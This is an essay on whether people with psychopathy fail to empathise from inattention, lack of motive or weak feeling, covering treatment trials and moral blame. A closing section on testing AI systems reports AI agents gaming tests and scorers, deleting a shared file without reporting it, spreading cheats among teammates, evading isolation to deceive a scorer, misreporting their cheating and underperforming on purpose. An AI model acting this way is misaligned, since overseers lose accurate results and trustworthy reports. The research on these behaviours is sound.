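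The researchers relied on earlier studies in which similar patients had difficulty empathising, and didn't test this ability themselves. In one of those studies, participants overheard someone describing a personal tragedy before they played a game about dividing money. Healthy people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage did not. Nobody told the participants to empathise, and generosity cost them money. Offenders with psychopathy could do a similar task twice, first without an instruction and then after being asked to try to empathise. This would show whether a stronger response on request makes them more willing to help.

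### From an injury to a developmental condition

The amygdala patients were 48 years old on average and had lived with the damage for 11 years, so most had grown up with two healthy amygdalae. On Blair's theory, someone who loses one at 37 has already learned from other people's tears that hurting people is bad, and may have decades of friendships and habits that keep him interested in how others feel. A child whose amygdala works poorly might never learn that lesson or form those friendships and habits.

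The lesion studies are therefore weak evidence against the idea that an adult needs an undamaged amygdala to want to empathise. They provide much less evidence about whether a child needs one to develop that wish. Both studies also excluded people with developmental epilepsy, learning disabilities or personality disorders that came before the injury. This makes it easier to attribute a result to the injury, but it removes the people whose development was most likely to have been unusual.

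Brain injury also differs from psychopathy because a stroke or an operation destroys working tissue, whereas studies of psychopathy have mostly found differences in how strongly intact regions respond. A patient known as EVR was a happily married father and community leader until surgeons removed a large tumour, leaving him with prefrontal damage and a profoundly changed personality. His case is good evidence that adults need the prefrontal region to behave considerately, but it doesn't show that people who have been callous since childhood have the same fault.

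People whose prefrontal damage dates from early childhood would make a better comparison. Researchers have already studied their social and moral behaviour, and could next give them the choice between the two decks. If they avoided empathy and people injured as adults did not, that would suggest that the damaged region helps to build the motivation to empathise but is less necessary for keeping it.

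### When more than one explanation is true

The three explanations can also be true of the same person. A man might look away from his victim because he doesn't want to feel sorry for her. His motive lowers u by directing his attention elsewhere, so the crying task would raise his response to 10, as the attention account predicts. To detect the motive, researchers would have to vary how much he could lose by feeling sorry for her, while letting him look wherever he liked. If he looks away more when he has more to lose, a motive is directing his attention. If he misses the crying only when he is busy with something else, the bottleneck is a better explanation.

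Weak feelings could also make empathy seem not worth the effort. Suppose that empathising takes effort worth 7 and that people gain 1, in closeness or gratitude, for every unit of feeling. Someone with an A of 10 would gain 3 overall and make the effort, while someone with an A of 5 would lose 2 and decline. A bonus of 3 would persuade the second person to empathise, but his feeling would still reach only 5. Researchers who recorded only his choices would conclude that he had merely lacked motivation, so they need to measure both how often people choose empathy and how strongly they respond when they do. The lesion studies measured the choices but not the strength of the response.

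Moul, Killcross and Dadds combined attention and emotion in a different way in *A model of differential amygdala activation in psychopathy* (2012). They argue that it makes no sense to treat the amygdala as a single unit. In their model, the basolateral amygdala is underactive, while the central amygdala is as active as in other people or more so. This might explain why some experiments find a weak amygdala response and others a normal or strong one, since a scan that does not separate the two parts could show either. Such a scan could therefore hardly refute the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure the two parts separately and predict in advance which task should affect which part.

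*Unzipping empathy in psychopathy* (2021) introduces the Zipper model of empathy, which draws on all these ideas. The model treats affective and cognitive empathy as two sides of a zip that come together in mature empathy, so that a person both understands someone's distress and is moved by it. In psychopathy the zip stays largely open. The model combines a weak emotional response with Blair's earlier theory of how distress inhibits violence and with the difference between automatic and goal-directed attention, and it traces these problems to the same two parts of the amygdala. It also includes motivation, because psychopaths are said to leave the zip open while they pursue selfish goals.

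The metaphor is a useful reminder that someone can have both kinds of empathy and fail to combine them. But a model that includes weak feeling, narrow attention and selfish goals can fit almost any result. To make it testable, researchers need to say how much each contributes, and in whom. *Designing a neuroclinical assessment of empathy deficits in psychopathy* (2023) takes a step towards this by proposing physiological and behavioural tests based on the model. The tests would be more informative if researchers also varied the task and what the person stood to gain, because all three explanations could account for a weak bodily response during ordinary watching.

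### Different causes in different people

People with the same PCL-R total may fail to empathise for different reasons. According to *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, problems with affective empathy tend to accompany Factor 1 and problems with cognitive empathy tend to accompany Factor 2, and people may need conscious effort to compensate for the cognitive problems. An instruction to empathise might therefore help one man understand a situation he had misread, but lead another to imitate a feeling he lacks.

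In Sebastian and colleagues' experiment, looking near frightened eyes made no detectable difference to the callous boys. The boys with conduct problems but lower callous traits were about 30 milliseconds slower when the eyes were frightened than when they were calm, and their left amygdala responded more. The boys who slowed most tended to have the largest increase in amygdala activity (a correlation of .50). These boys seem to have had trouble ignoring fear, so telling them to pay more attention to it might only upset them.

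Researchers also distinguish between callous young people who are anxious and those who are not. *In the eyes of the beholder* reports that adolescents with "primary" callous traits, the less anxious kind, are less inclined to turn towards signs of distress. But such divisions don't always show up in behaviour. In one experiment included in *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, Schwenck and colleagues tested 70 children with conduct disorder and found that those with high callous traits recognised emotions about as quickly and accurately as those with lower ones.

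*Rational, emotional, or both?*, the study of moral dilemmas, also found differences between traits. It compared two ways of showing 60 offenders an emotional face. After some dilemmas, they saw distressed faces and guessed whether their victim was a man or a woman. After others, they had to say which emotion they had probably caused. When they had to think about the emotion, offenders with more antisocial traits found it less acceptable to sacrifice one person for many. Those with more affective traits, such as callousness, tended to find it more acceptable, but this second result was not quite statistically significant.

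Opposite effects like these would partly cancel out in a comparison based on total PCL-R scores. But the pattern may be due to chance, because the researchers ran 17 statistical models and the offenders' answers about what they would actually do did not change in the same way.

If causes differ between people, averages can mislead. Suppose half the men in a group have normal feelings but narrow attention, and the other half have weak feelings. In the crying task, the first half would respond at 10 and the second at 5, for an average of 7.5. Researchers might conclude that psychopathy involves a mild loss of feeling, although no man in the group has one. To avoid this mistake, they would have to test each man many times under each condition and check whether the results fall into separate clusters.

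## What does each explanation imply for treatment and blame?

If the man taking his sister's television doesn't notice that she is crying, he may need practice at noticing. If he notices but has no reason to care, he needs to be given one. If he feels too little, the best time to help him may have been when he was three. The explanations also matter for blame, because we usually forgive people more readily when they are unable to do something than when they are unwilling.

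### Training offenders to notice context

Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2015), in *Altering the Cognitive-Affective Dysfunctions of Psychopathic and Externalizing Offender Subtypes*, tested a treatment based on the attention account. They randomly assigned 124 male prisoners to one of two kinds of computer training, each lasting an hour a week for six weeks. All the men had many of the impulsive and antisocial traits in Factor 2. Those above the sample's median on Factor 1 formed the psychopathy group. The rest formed an "externalising" group, meaning people who tend to act on impulse and overreact to emotion. Because the researchers did not use the usual cut-off for psychopathy, a PCL-R total of 30, some men in the psychopathy group may have scored below it.

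The researchers designed one programme for the psychopathy group to train attention to context. In a talk for PBS Wisconsin, Baskin-Sommers described its three games. In one, players won points by choosing an elephant over a giraffe, until the elephant suddenly began to lose them points and they had to switch. In another, they classified a string of letters or numbers, using different buttons depending on the colour of a box. In the third, they pressed a button to show which way a pair of eyes was looking, or the opposite button if the face showed that day's target emotion, such as fear.

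The other programme, designed for the externalising group, had men practise self-control, for example by holding their breath or stopping a response when money was at stake. Half the men in each group received the training meant for them, and half received the other. Before and after the six weeks, everyone did five different tasks, including a startle test with the threat of a shock.

Across these five tasks, men in the psychopathy group scored 0.31 for improvement after the context training and −0.15 after the self-control training. On the three tasks chosen to reveal attention problems in psychopathy, they scored 0.42 and −0.12. The scores are standardised, so zero is the average change in the whole sample. Men who received the matching training improved more than the others, but the scores don't measure how much anyone improved.

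Both programmes took the same amount of time, so extra contact with researchers cannot explain the result. However, the researchers analysed only 103 of the 124 men, leaving out 21 because prisons had transferred them or their results were extreme outliers. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, especially if they are removed because of how they performed.

None of the five tasks measured empathy. Researchers could test whether the training turns an ability to empathise into a habit by showing the men Meffert's films before and after it, without telling them to empathise. Nobody appears to have done this.

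The 2015 paper also didn't measure behaviour outside the laboratory. In her talk, Baskin-Sommers said that two months after the context training, men with psychopathy had less severe disciplinary reports in prison, while those who had done the self-control training hardly changed. She looked at severity because whether a prisoner gets a report depends partly on his unit and the officer on duty. That is reasonable, but she could also have counted the reports, and researchers who don't choose a measure in advance have more than one chance of a positive result.

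A larger trial, Mind Research Network's *Matching Treatments to Cognitive Deficits in Offenders With Substance Use Disorders*, aims to recruit 288 prisoners and follow them for six months after release. The researchers will record drug use and crime, which matter much more than scores on a computer game. The registry entry, *NCT06981351* (2025), lists no measure of empathy and gives an expected completion date of May 2029.

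The attention account also suggests a simpler approach, which is to change what other people say to someone with psychopathy. Baskin-Sommers had just received funding to train prison officers to do this. An officer who gives a prisoner a disciplinary report might ask "What happened from my perspective?" instead of "Do you know what you did?". The question prompts the prisoner to consider the officer's view, so he doesn't have to think of doing so himself. This approach would be less useful after his release, when few people will phrase their complaints so carefully.

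### Giving people a reason to behave better

No published trial appears to have tested whether changing incentives or values makes people with psychopathy empathise more. In *A Motivational Framework for Psychopathy*, Groat and Shane discuss what their theory could mean for treatment, but this is only a proposal.

*Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) describes the closest evidence, which comes from a programme for young offenders at the Mendota Mental Health Institute. Each day, staff used a points system to reward the young people for good behaviour the day before. Among those high in psychopathic traits, the ones who spent more of their time in the programme were less likely to reoffend violently than those who stayed mainly in ordinary youth prisons. In another study of the programme, participants reported fewer psychopathic traits after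 treatment.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing people who spent different amounts of time at Mendota. Whatever determined how long they stayed, such as how well they got on with staff, may also have affected whether they reoffended. All the replications come from the same institution, and the treatment included more than the points system.

Even if the rewards caused the improvement, the boys earned them for good behaviour, not for empathy. A boy can earn points by apologising without feeling sorry. Chinchilla and colleagues note that young people with conduct problems and callous traits respond to rewards, but respond less to punishment than others with conduct problems do. Rewards could therefore work on someone with weak feelings for other people, as long as he wants the reward. Potential victims would be safer either way, but Mendota's success would not show that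 the motivational account is right.

Some programmes for adults try to change what people want. The High-Risk Intervention Programme builds motivation by discussing realistic aspirations with prisoners who have psychopathy. Chromis, developed in an English prison, helps violent offenders form more sociable goals. Chinchilla and colleagues recommend building on both programmes but don't report trial results for either.

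### Starting in childhood

If people with psychopathy never learned from other people's distress, treatment should start early, while a child can still learn. Researchers have tried teaching children to recognise distress and helping parents to be warmer. These trials mostly involve children with conduct problems, only some of whom will grow up to have psychopathy.

In 2012 Dadds and colleagues published a trial with 195 children aged 6 to 16. Some families received ordinary parent training, and others also received training in recognising emotions. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the combination worked better for children with strong callous traits, improving their empathy and reducing their conduct problems. But better emotion recognition or affective empathy did not explain the reduction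 in conduct problems. The training seems to have helped, but not in the way we would expect if the children's main problem was a weak response to distress.

*Impact VR* (2025) tested emotion training in virtual reality with 110 young people aged 10 to 17 who had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for serious and persistent antisocial behaviour. Half did four weekly sessions of about 25 minutes, in which they identified emotions and dealt with conflicts between characters. The other half had a single 25-minute session with slides about facial expressions. Three months later, callous traits were lower in the virtual-reality group than in the comparison group, according to ratings by both the young people and their caregivers.

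The virtual-reality group also became less aggressive when provoked, but the groups did not differ in proactive aggression, which people use to get something they want. This result does not fit the affective-deficit account well, because learning from a victim's tears should prevent proactive aggression, such as the boy hitting his brother for a toy. However, participants started with an average proactive score of only 2.4, so there was little room for improvement. The virtual-reality group also had four times as much training as the comparison group and probably enjoyed it more, which could have affected how people answered the questionnaires.

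Fleming and colleagues tested parental warmth more directly, in 43 families with children aged 3 to 7 who had conduct problems and high callous traits. In the standard treatment, a therapist behind a one-way mirror coached parents through a headset as they played with their child and, later, set limits. The adapted treatment added coaching in warmth and affection, tokens for good behaviour, and seven sessions on recognising and responding to distress.

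Conduct problems and callous traits improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them during treatment. Over the next three months, the adapted group kept its gains in conduct better on one of the main measures. Parents' ratings showed improvement beyond measurement error in the frequency of conduct problems for 87 per cent of the children who completed either treatment, but in affective empathy for only 10 per cent. The adapted treatment combined warmth, emotion training and rewards, so we cannot tell from its small advantage which of these mattered.

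Other evidence suggests that less harsh parenting helps. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes a randomised trial of parent training with 66 families. Psychopathy scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations among the children whose parents received the training, and most of the improvement remained 20 months later. The fall in callous traits was linked to mothers becoming less harsh and more consistent. Shared genes might explain why callous children tend to have harsher parents, but Chinchilla and colleagues also cite research in which good parenting by an adoptive mother protected children with an inherited risk of callousness.

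There seems to be no comparable trial of restoring feeling in adults diagnosed with psychopathy. Evidence on treatment is limited even for antisocial personality disorder, a broader and more common diagnosis. *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* describes a review of 19 randomised trials that compared 18 psychotherapies with usual treatment, and concludes that people with this disorder still have no evidence-based treatment.

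### Does being unable to empathise excuse harm?

One argument for excusing people with psychopathy is that they can't respond to other people's suffering, and nobody is to blame for failing to do what they can't do. If they can respond but are unwilling to, this argument fails. The experiments in which offenders responded on request seem to support blaming them, although philosophers disagree about what "can" means.

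But we blame the man for taking the television, not for failing to feel his sister's distress. He could leave it where it is without feeling anything for her, just as people return a lost wallet without sharing the owner's distress. An inability to empathise therefore excuses the theft only if he needs empathy to recognise a good reason not to steal, or to act on that reason.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) separates recognising reasons from acting on them. Roughly, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from his own way of making decisions (his "mechanism") and this mechanism responds to reasons well enough. It must lead him to recognise a sensible range of reasons, including some moral ones (receptivity), and be able to lead him to act on the reasons he recognises (reactivity). Fischer and Ravizza set a low standard for reactivity,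 requiring only that in some possible situation the same mechanism would lead him to act differently because he had a good reason to.

### Failing to notice

Suppose the attention account is right, and the man would have noticed his sister's tears if a friend had pointed them out. We blame some people for not noticing things. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message can't excuse himself by saying he didn't see her, because he chose to look at his phone. The man with the television did not choose to have narrow attention. But if people have told him for years that he doesn't notice when they are upset, he has had a chance to do something about it, such as stopping to ask.

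Fischer and Ravizza's theory is harder to apply here, because it depends on how the mechanism that actually operated would respond to other reasons. If a friend's prompt only gives that same mechanism new information, the man is receptive to his sister's distress. If the prompt makes him use a different mechanism, we can infer little from his response about his responsibility when nobody prompts him. The theory doesn't give a precise rule for deciding when two mechanisms are the same.

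Inattention is a poor excuse for theft. A man who steals a television knows that it belongs to someone else, and he doesn't need to see the owner cry to know that he shouldn't take it. Inattention is a better excuse for harm that a person can notice only by watching someone's reaction, such as continuing to tease a friend who has stopped laughing.

### Declining to care

The man seems more blameworthy if he avoids sharing his sister's distress because it might stop him from taking the television, since he has then noticed a reason to stop and kept it from affecting him.

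Even if he never chose to care so little about her, that alone would not excuse him, because nobody chooses all their motives and we could hardly blame anyone by that standard. A better objection to blaming him is that caring may be much harder for him than for others. We expect less of people when something takes them unusual effort, so this could reduce his blame without removing it. The objection is stronger if avoiding empathy has become automatic than if he decides to do it each time.

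Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity makes it easy to hold him responsible. If he would put the television down when a police car arrived, he can react to reasons, and on their view someone who can react to one reason can react to others. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects with the example of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. This man can react to one very strong reason, but it seems unfair to blame him for missing the wedding. Similarly, the fact that a man would stop for the police doesn't show that he could stop for his sister.

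An experiment that Baskin-Sommers described in her talk suggests that people with psychopathy can recognise a reason without acting on it. Participants chose one of two circles, won or lost points, and then saw what the other circle would have given them. People higher in psychopathy reported at least as much regret as others, but their regret did not influence their later choices. Those whose choices were less influenced by regret also tended to have been in prison more often. Losing points is not a moral reason, though, so this is only indirect evidence about how people with psychopathy respond to someone else's suffering.

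### Knowing that something is wrong without feeling it

On the affective-deficit account, the man knows that he is hurting his sister and that people call this wrong, but her distress doesn't feel bad to him. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2007 that psychopaths are not morally responsible because they cannot grasp how a moral wrong differs from a broken convention. Such a person would know that people object both to robbing his sister and to wearing the wrong clothes to her wedding, but not why the robbery is so much more serious. If this is right, he isn't receptive to moral reasons, so he fails Fischer and Ravizza's test.

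Blair's early experiments supported this argument, because people with psychopathy did not distinguish moral wrongs from broken conventions in the usual way. But Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl did not replicate this finding in 2012 and 2014 (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018). More recent evidence suggests that people with psychopathy may make fairly normal moral judgements, so some philosophers have concluded that they may well have the abilities needed for responsibility. Heidi Maibom had already argued in 2008 that psychopaths have deficits in moral understanding but do not lack the capacity for it.

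Levy's supporters can reply that a correct answer does not prove understanding. A colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and answer questions about them correctly, and a prisoner could likewise learn that hitting people is "really" wrong and breaking a dress code is not. This is a fair point, but if correct answers don't prove understanding, wrong answers on the same test are also weaker evidence that someone lacks it.

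Another possible reply is that the later studies included too many people who were not really psychopaths. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, whose article Jurjako and colleagues introduce, suggests that the usual measures may be too inclusive and proposes excluding people without the moral deficits he considers essential to psychopathy. This might produce more consistent results, but researchers who select only people with poor moral understanding can't then use them to show that psychopathy causes that deficit.

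This dispute reflects an older one about whether morality depends on feeling. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement is grounded in emotion, and several have cited psychopaths' lack of empathy and guilt as evidence. Rationalists hold that moral judgement depends mainly on the ability to reason. They think a man can understand through reasoning that his sister's pain matters to her as his own matters to him, and that he has no good reason to count only his own. Jeanette Kennett has argued that such reasoning can be enough, because some autistic people have difficulty with empathy but care a great deal about doing what is right.

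The usual reply is that autism and psychopathy affect different kinds of empathy. An autistic person may struggle to tell that someone is upset but be distressed on learning it. Such a person lacks some cognitive empathy but still has concern for others. The example therefore shows that we can't infer a lack of moral understanding from low empathy in general, but it doesn't show that someone without concern could understand morality.

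Matthew Talbert goes further, arguing that psychopaths can deserve blame even if they cannot understand moral reasons. A man who knows that he is hurting his sister and carries on treats her pain as unimportant, and she has good reason to resent it. Levy would reply that his action doesn't express real ill will towards her if he can't see why her pain should count. We don't resent a crocodile for being indifferent to its prey, but the man, unlike a crocodile, can consider whether his sister objects, and he can keep a promise or follow a rule when it suits him.

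For serious crimes such as theft and assault, the case for at least some responsibility seems stronger. A man doesn't need to share a victim's pain to know that he is causing it and that the victim has not agreed to it. Missing feeling would be a more convincing excuse for someone who had never felt concern for anyone, but most of the evidence is that feelings are weaker on average, not absent. Weaker feelings may still justify less blame, because they make temptation harder to resist.

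### What a court could do with this

According to Baskin-Sommers, US law does not treat psychopathy as a serious mental illness, so it cannot support a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. Lawyers sometimes raise it to argue for a lighter sentence, with inconsistent results. She points out that the law usually treats emotional disturbance as too much emotion, and asks whether too little could damage a person's control over their actions just as much.

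To apply any of these arguments, a court would have to know why a particular defendant did not respond to his victim. It could not learn this from his PCL-R total. The defendant would also have a strong reason to do badly on any test of how well he can empathise.

Some philosophers propose dividing psychopaths into "successful" ones, who avoid prison, and "unsuccessful" ones, who do not. Jurjako and colleagues explain that successful psychopaths may have better than average reasoning and self-control, which would make them accountable even if unsuccessful ones are not. Oddly, courts would then have the least reason to blame the psychopaths they see most often.

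An excuse could also harm a defendant more than it helps him. If he persuades a judge that he cannot respond to other people's suffering, he gives the judge a reason to think that he will hurt someone again. Some authors have suggested that psychopaths may lack the capacities needed to be full members of society with equal rights and duties. A defendant who accepts blame can at least claim to be someone who could have acted differently.

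## How does the distinction apply to testing AI systems?

People who test AI systems also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls capabilities and propensities. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write an email dismissing an employee, and mentions that the employee's father died last week. If she asks for a considerate email, which tests a capability, the chatbot includes condolences and offers the employee time to sort things out. If she asks only for an email, which tests a propensity, it writes three blunt lines.

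### Best effort and default behaviour

In a capability test, evaluators try to get the best possible performance from a system. They may rewrite the instructions (the prompt), train the system further on similar tasks, or use more computing so that it can try many times. In a propensity test, they give it ordinary instructions in many situations and count how often it behaves in a certain way. One success in a hundred attempts may be enough to show a capability, but it is a propensity of only 1 per cent.

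Shevlane and colleagues wrote about "dangerous capabilities" in 2023. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk comes from capabilities and propensities together. A system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks may still do it badly if it favours one sex.

A system that fails a capability test may still have the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. The evaluators may have used a poor prompt, just as Decety's instruction may have been a poor way to bring out empathy. Models can also deliberately underperform on tests.

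Propensities need a different kind of measurement from capabilities, because it is possible to have too much of one. A chatbot that offers condolences whenever someone asks for help with a spreadsheet is too considerate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and calculate the chance of success as

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply success falls near the limits, and A makes the highest possible chance of success equal to 1. If no amount of the propensity is too much, the second curve drops out, leaving a standard formula for a capability.

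One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is best because it has the highest average payout, $15. On a scale of caution centred on zero, they set the limits for this question at −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1, which their method steepens a little for narrow ranges, a model at −1 always chooses correctly and a model at 1 does so about half the time. A very cautious model at 3 chooses correctly only about 4 per cent of the time, because it nearly always takes the $10.

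The researchers used easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities improved the predictions. But the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one extreme or the other, so the method may be less accurate for the smaller differences between models without such prompts.

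### Knowing what someone believes without using it

Suppose a carton of milk has gone sour, and a shopper who can't see inside carries it to the till. Some language models correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, but have trouble predicting whether she will pay for it or put it back, even though the second question should be easy for anyone who can answer the first.

*SimpleToM* (2024) introduced a test of this kind, with separate questions about what a person knows, what the person will do, and whether the behaviour was reasonable. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave it to three models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about people's mental states but only 28.9 per cent of those about their behaviour.

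Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have predicted behaviour more accurately than the model did. This suggests that its errors were systematic. It may have relied on what the reader knows rather than what the shopper knows, and so predicted that the shopper would put the milk back because it is sour. This would resemble the egocentric interference in the experiment with the avatar and the red dots.

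When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the person's mental state, its accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2 per cent. They consider whether the model lacks some of the reasoning it needs to get from a belief to an action, or has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it consistently. The improvement favours the second explanation, but the accuracy is still not far above chance. As they point out, these results don't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, or that it could never do better.

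Worked examples gave mixed results. When the prompt included an answered question about a similar situation, Llama's accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0 per cent, but its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Another model, GPT-oss-20B, reached 73.4 per cent on behaviour after seeing examples from unrelated situations. This is better evidence that a model had knowledge it was not using, because those examples could reveal little about the story being tested.

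All three models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026, so we may learn little about current chatbots from the size of the gap. The gap also varied between tests. On one test about how beliefs change over time, the third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the beliefs.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

The best measurements of propensity concern cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. Evaluators call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. Cheating can overlap with a lack of consideration, though the two are different. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished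 without reporting this.

That example comes from tests by the security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, so models from the same company can differ greatly.

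The ranking of the best models is less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may be nearly as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. If the scenarios were typical of ordinary use, even a model with a rate of 0.8 per cent would cheat 8,000 times in a million runs.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined for cheating did cheat in tests of hacking skills. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent for three successive OpenAI models, each over 475 runs. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that how likely a model was to cheat was unrelated to its capability. AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to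 cheat*, says more cautiously that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability".

Asking models about their cheating did not work well, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Researchers have a similar problem when they rely on people with psychopathy to describe their own empathy. A model's answer may be even less informative, because nobody knows how well it reflects what happened inside the model.

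A propensity to cheat can also spoil a capability test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average they passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Counting every pass would have substantially overestimated what the models could do legitimately.

Kouremetis then compared ordinary prompts with prompts that forbade cheating, much as Meffert compared watching with trying to empathise. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more when told not to, but this may be due to chance, because Kouremetis ran each model only once per task under each prompt.

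### Cheating after a teammate cheats

A model's default behaviour also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code failed. They could pass this test only by writing code that tricked it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

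In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Team record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Team record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
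| Team record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid's preferred explanation is that the agents treat acceptance as permission. The second row supports this, because those agents had seen no cheat to copy but cheated after reading one extra sentence about how acceptance worked. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

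But seeing a teammate cheat also shows an agent how to do it. When Vaid showed agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Some of the agents working alone may have followed the rule because they had not found a way to break it. In that case, part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent came from agents learning how to cheat rather than from a change in their willingness.

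Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is still unclear how often cheating starts and spreads by itself. It can happen on a large scale. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer.

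### Three diagnoses of a blunt email

The three explanations of the "can but don't" pattern suggest three possible reasons why the chatbot might write a considerate email when the manager asks for one and a blunt one otherwise. As with people, the difference between the two emails cannot show which reason is right.

The chatbot may represent the employee's grief in its internal activity but not use that information when writing the email, which resembles the attention account. The simplest test is to remind the chatbot that the employee is grieving, without asking it to be kind. If the email becomes considerate, the chatbot can use the information when reminded of it. The reminder could also act as a hint about what the manager wants, so researchers should examine the model's internal activity as well.

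They can do this with a probe, a simple program trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's activity. Vaid used one to look for signs that a small open model treated cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so the label may have added little.

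If a probe detects grief while the chatbot writes a blunt email, the information is present but may not affect the writing. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen that internal signal without changing the prompt and see whether the email becomes kinder.

A second diagnosis, similar to the motivational account, is that training rewarded something other than consideration. Perhaps the people who rated the chatbot's answers preferred short emails. Unlike a person, a model can be copied, so researchers could train two copies on the same requests, rewarding one for brevity and the other for treating the recipient well. They would then give both an unrelated task, such as drawing up a holiday rota, without mentioning consideration. If both copies were equally good at recognising people's circumstances but only the second took them into account, the reward would explain the difference.

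Such an experiment would show that rewards can create or remove the gap, but the original chatbot's gap might have another cause. To test whether rewards caused it, researchers would need to compare versions of the chatbot saved before and after its own training with rewards. AISI's view that training techniques shape cheating fits this explanation. Faisal also describes Anthropic research that fits it, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

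The third diagnosis is that the considerate email imitates care, but nothing behind it would keep the chatbot considerate afterwards. This is the closest equivalent to the affective-deficit account. *The compassion illusion* describes systems that choose replies based on the intensity of an emotion and the course of the conversation, without understanding the feeling itself.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot stays considerate without being told to. They could ask it to be considerate at the start of a long job, then remove the instruction and give it an incentive to be less considerate, such as a higher score for finishing quickly. If it immediately stopped taking people's circumstances into account, its consideration had probably depended entirely on the instruction. If it continued, something in the model or the earlier conversation would be sustaining the behaviour. That could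 be a habit from training, not necessarily a feeling.

Vaid found that after seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The effect seems to have depended largely on the earlier text still being in the model's context. A prompt that encourages consideration for others might likewise lose much of its effect once it is no longer in context.

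### Comparisons with psychopathy

Some researchers think current AI systems resemble people with psychopathy because both can identify feelings without sharing them. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) found that large language models did better than people on standard tests of cognitive empathy but worse on affective empathy. The affective result is hard to interpret because, if a test asks whether other people's sadness makes you sad, a model trained to deny having feelings will score low whatever happens inside it.

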